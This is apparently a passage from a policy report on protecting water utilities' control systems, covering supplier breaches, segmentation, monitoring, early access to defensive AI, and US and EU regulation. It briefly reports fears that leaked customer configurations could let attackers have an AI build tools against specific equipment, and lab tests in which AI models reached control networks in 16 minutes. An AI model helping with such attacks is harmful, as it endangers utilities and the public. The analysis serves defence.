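Gateways offer less protection against an attacker who comes in through a trusted supplier. In August 2026, a criminal group called Barracuda claimed responsibility for a break-in at Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities, and attackers leaked nearly 850,000 of its files. In SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, one security executive said the files included system designs and the configurations of particular customers. He fears that an attacker could use them to have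 an AI make tools for those customers' equipment. Nobody has reported such an attack, but the files could give attackers some of the site-specific knowledge they have usually lacked.

#### Segmentation

Some evidence from real break-ins suggests that segmentation helps. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says that intrusions moved more slowly and were easier to manage where the network had a clear structure. At the water utility in Monterrey, the attempt to get from the office network into the control systems failed. Neither is a controlled comparison, and organisations with clearly structured networks probably also have better staff.

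Rodda and Mavroudis object that the boundary becomes a single point of failure with defenceless controllers behind it. Solsona Zea and colleagues say most industrial sites don't have a proper boundary between office and plant. Suppliers' permanent connections often bypass the boundary and may not appear on the network diagram. This year's laboratory results with AI also suggest that a boundary will delay a capable model more often than it stops one. So segmentation is most useful at a plant where somebody will notice an attempt to get through the boundary.

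#### Monitoring

In the SANS survey, organisations detected 49 percent of the incidents within 24 hours. Most organisations without a response plan for industrial incidents took up to a week to detect one, while those that tested a plan every year could detect one in hours. Again, good management could explain both the plan and the quick detection.

Monitoring protects best against the rarer and more damaging attacks, because they take longer to prepare. An alarm that someone reads the next morning could well stop an attacker who needs another month to learn how to destroy a pump. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the control network in 16 minutes, so the same alarm won't stop an attacker who only wants to switch the pump off.

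It is also the hardest measure for a small utility to adopt. The software needs weeks to learn what normal traffic looks like at a given plant, and then somebody has to judge the alarms. Letting the software respond automatically is risky, because cutting off a controller could stop a production line or shut down a reactor. A town with one part-time computer technician should probably deal with its modems and passwords first, and share a monitoring service with its neighbours if it can.

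### Who got the defensive AI?

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but utilities were not the main beneficiaries. WaterISAC, the American water industry's security information centre, described the group in its notice *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) as a coalition of major technology and financial firms. It also warned that water utilities and pipelines were at particular risk because they rely on old industrial equipment. Solsona Zea and colleagues say that some of the companies with early access worked in industrial automation, but don't name them.

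A water utility could have done little about any controller flaws the model found, because only the manufacturer can change the code. It matters more whether manufacturers had access to the model. If they did, utilities will have trouble installing the fixes. Solsona Zea and colleagues expect many critical firmware patches to arrive at once, for devices that nobody can take offline. Early access for manufacturers helps most if they also publish instructions for protecting the equipment until the next shutdown.

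AI could help utilities more directly with routine work, such as listing their devices, checking new security notices against that list and finding forgotten modems. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, but that its best results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects. CSIS wants Congress to fund this work at local utilities, which can't be expected to pay for it themselves.

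The White House and Texas have started a pilot project, Project Watershed 250, in which private security companies look for weaknesses in water systems and help fix them at no charge to the utilities. Kramer and colleagues welcome the intention but think the project doesn't address the underlying causes. An inspection can find an exposed controller, but the town still needs someone to notice if a contractor later connects another one.

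A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would go further, with security standards that vary by utility size and $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Split equally among about 50,000 water systems of all sizes, the money would come to about $12,000 a year each. That might pay for a gateway and a few days of a specialist's time, but not an employee, so small systems would have to share staff.

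### What operators have to do by law

American water utilities have few legal duties on cybersecurity. In 2023 the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to the inspections that states already carry out, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). Kramer and colleagues say the agency has no clear authority to impose broad requirements, though it can act on a critical weakness in an emergency. The electricity grid has had binding cybersecurity rules for years, and the European Union regulates both operators and manufacturers.

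| Who | Main duties | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| US water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Assess their risks and keep an emergency plan | No general minimum standard for security |
| Smaller US water systems | Very few | Nearly everything |
| Operators of major US power stations and transmission equipment | Check for new patches at least every 35 days, then install them or plan another protection within 35 more | Most local distribution networks |
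| Medium and large utilities in the EU, under the NIS2 directive | Manage cyber risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident | Most small utilities |
| Makers of digital products sold in the EU, under the Cyber Resilience Act | Report flaws under attack within 24 hours, from September 2026, and supply security updates for new products, from December 2027 | Updates for most equipment sold before December 2027 |

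The American grid rule suits OT because it sets a deadline for deciding how to handle a patch without forcing a plant to stop. A utility can wait until the next shutdown to install the patch if it has a plan to reduce the risk until then. A similar rule for water would be reasonable for a big city but pointless for a town whose controllers have no passwords. The town would do better with a short list of requirements, starting with keeping controllers off the open internet.

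There is a little evidence that regulation works. In the SANS survey, sites with mandatory security rules had about as many incidents as other sites, but about 50 percent fewer financial losses and risks to safety. However, only about 73 of the 330 respondents (22 percent) had an incident. Of those, nine or ten (13 percent) reported financial losses or compromised data, and about six reported a risk to safety. A handful of cases could have produced the difference. Regulated sites also tend to be larger and richer, which could explain it too.

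The European law for manufacturers addresses a cause of delay that operators can't fix. It will normally require manufacturers to provide security updates for at least five years, and for longer if people can expect to use the product for longer. That should help a utility that buys a controller in 2028. But a controller from 2015 could remain in service until the 2040s, and its owner will still depend on the manufacturer choosing to provide updates or on a well-guarded gateway.
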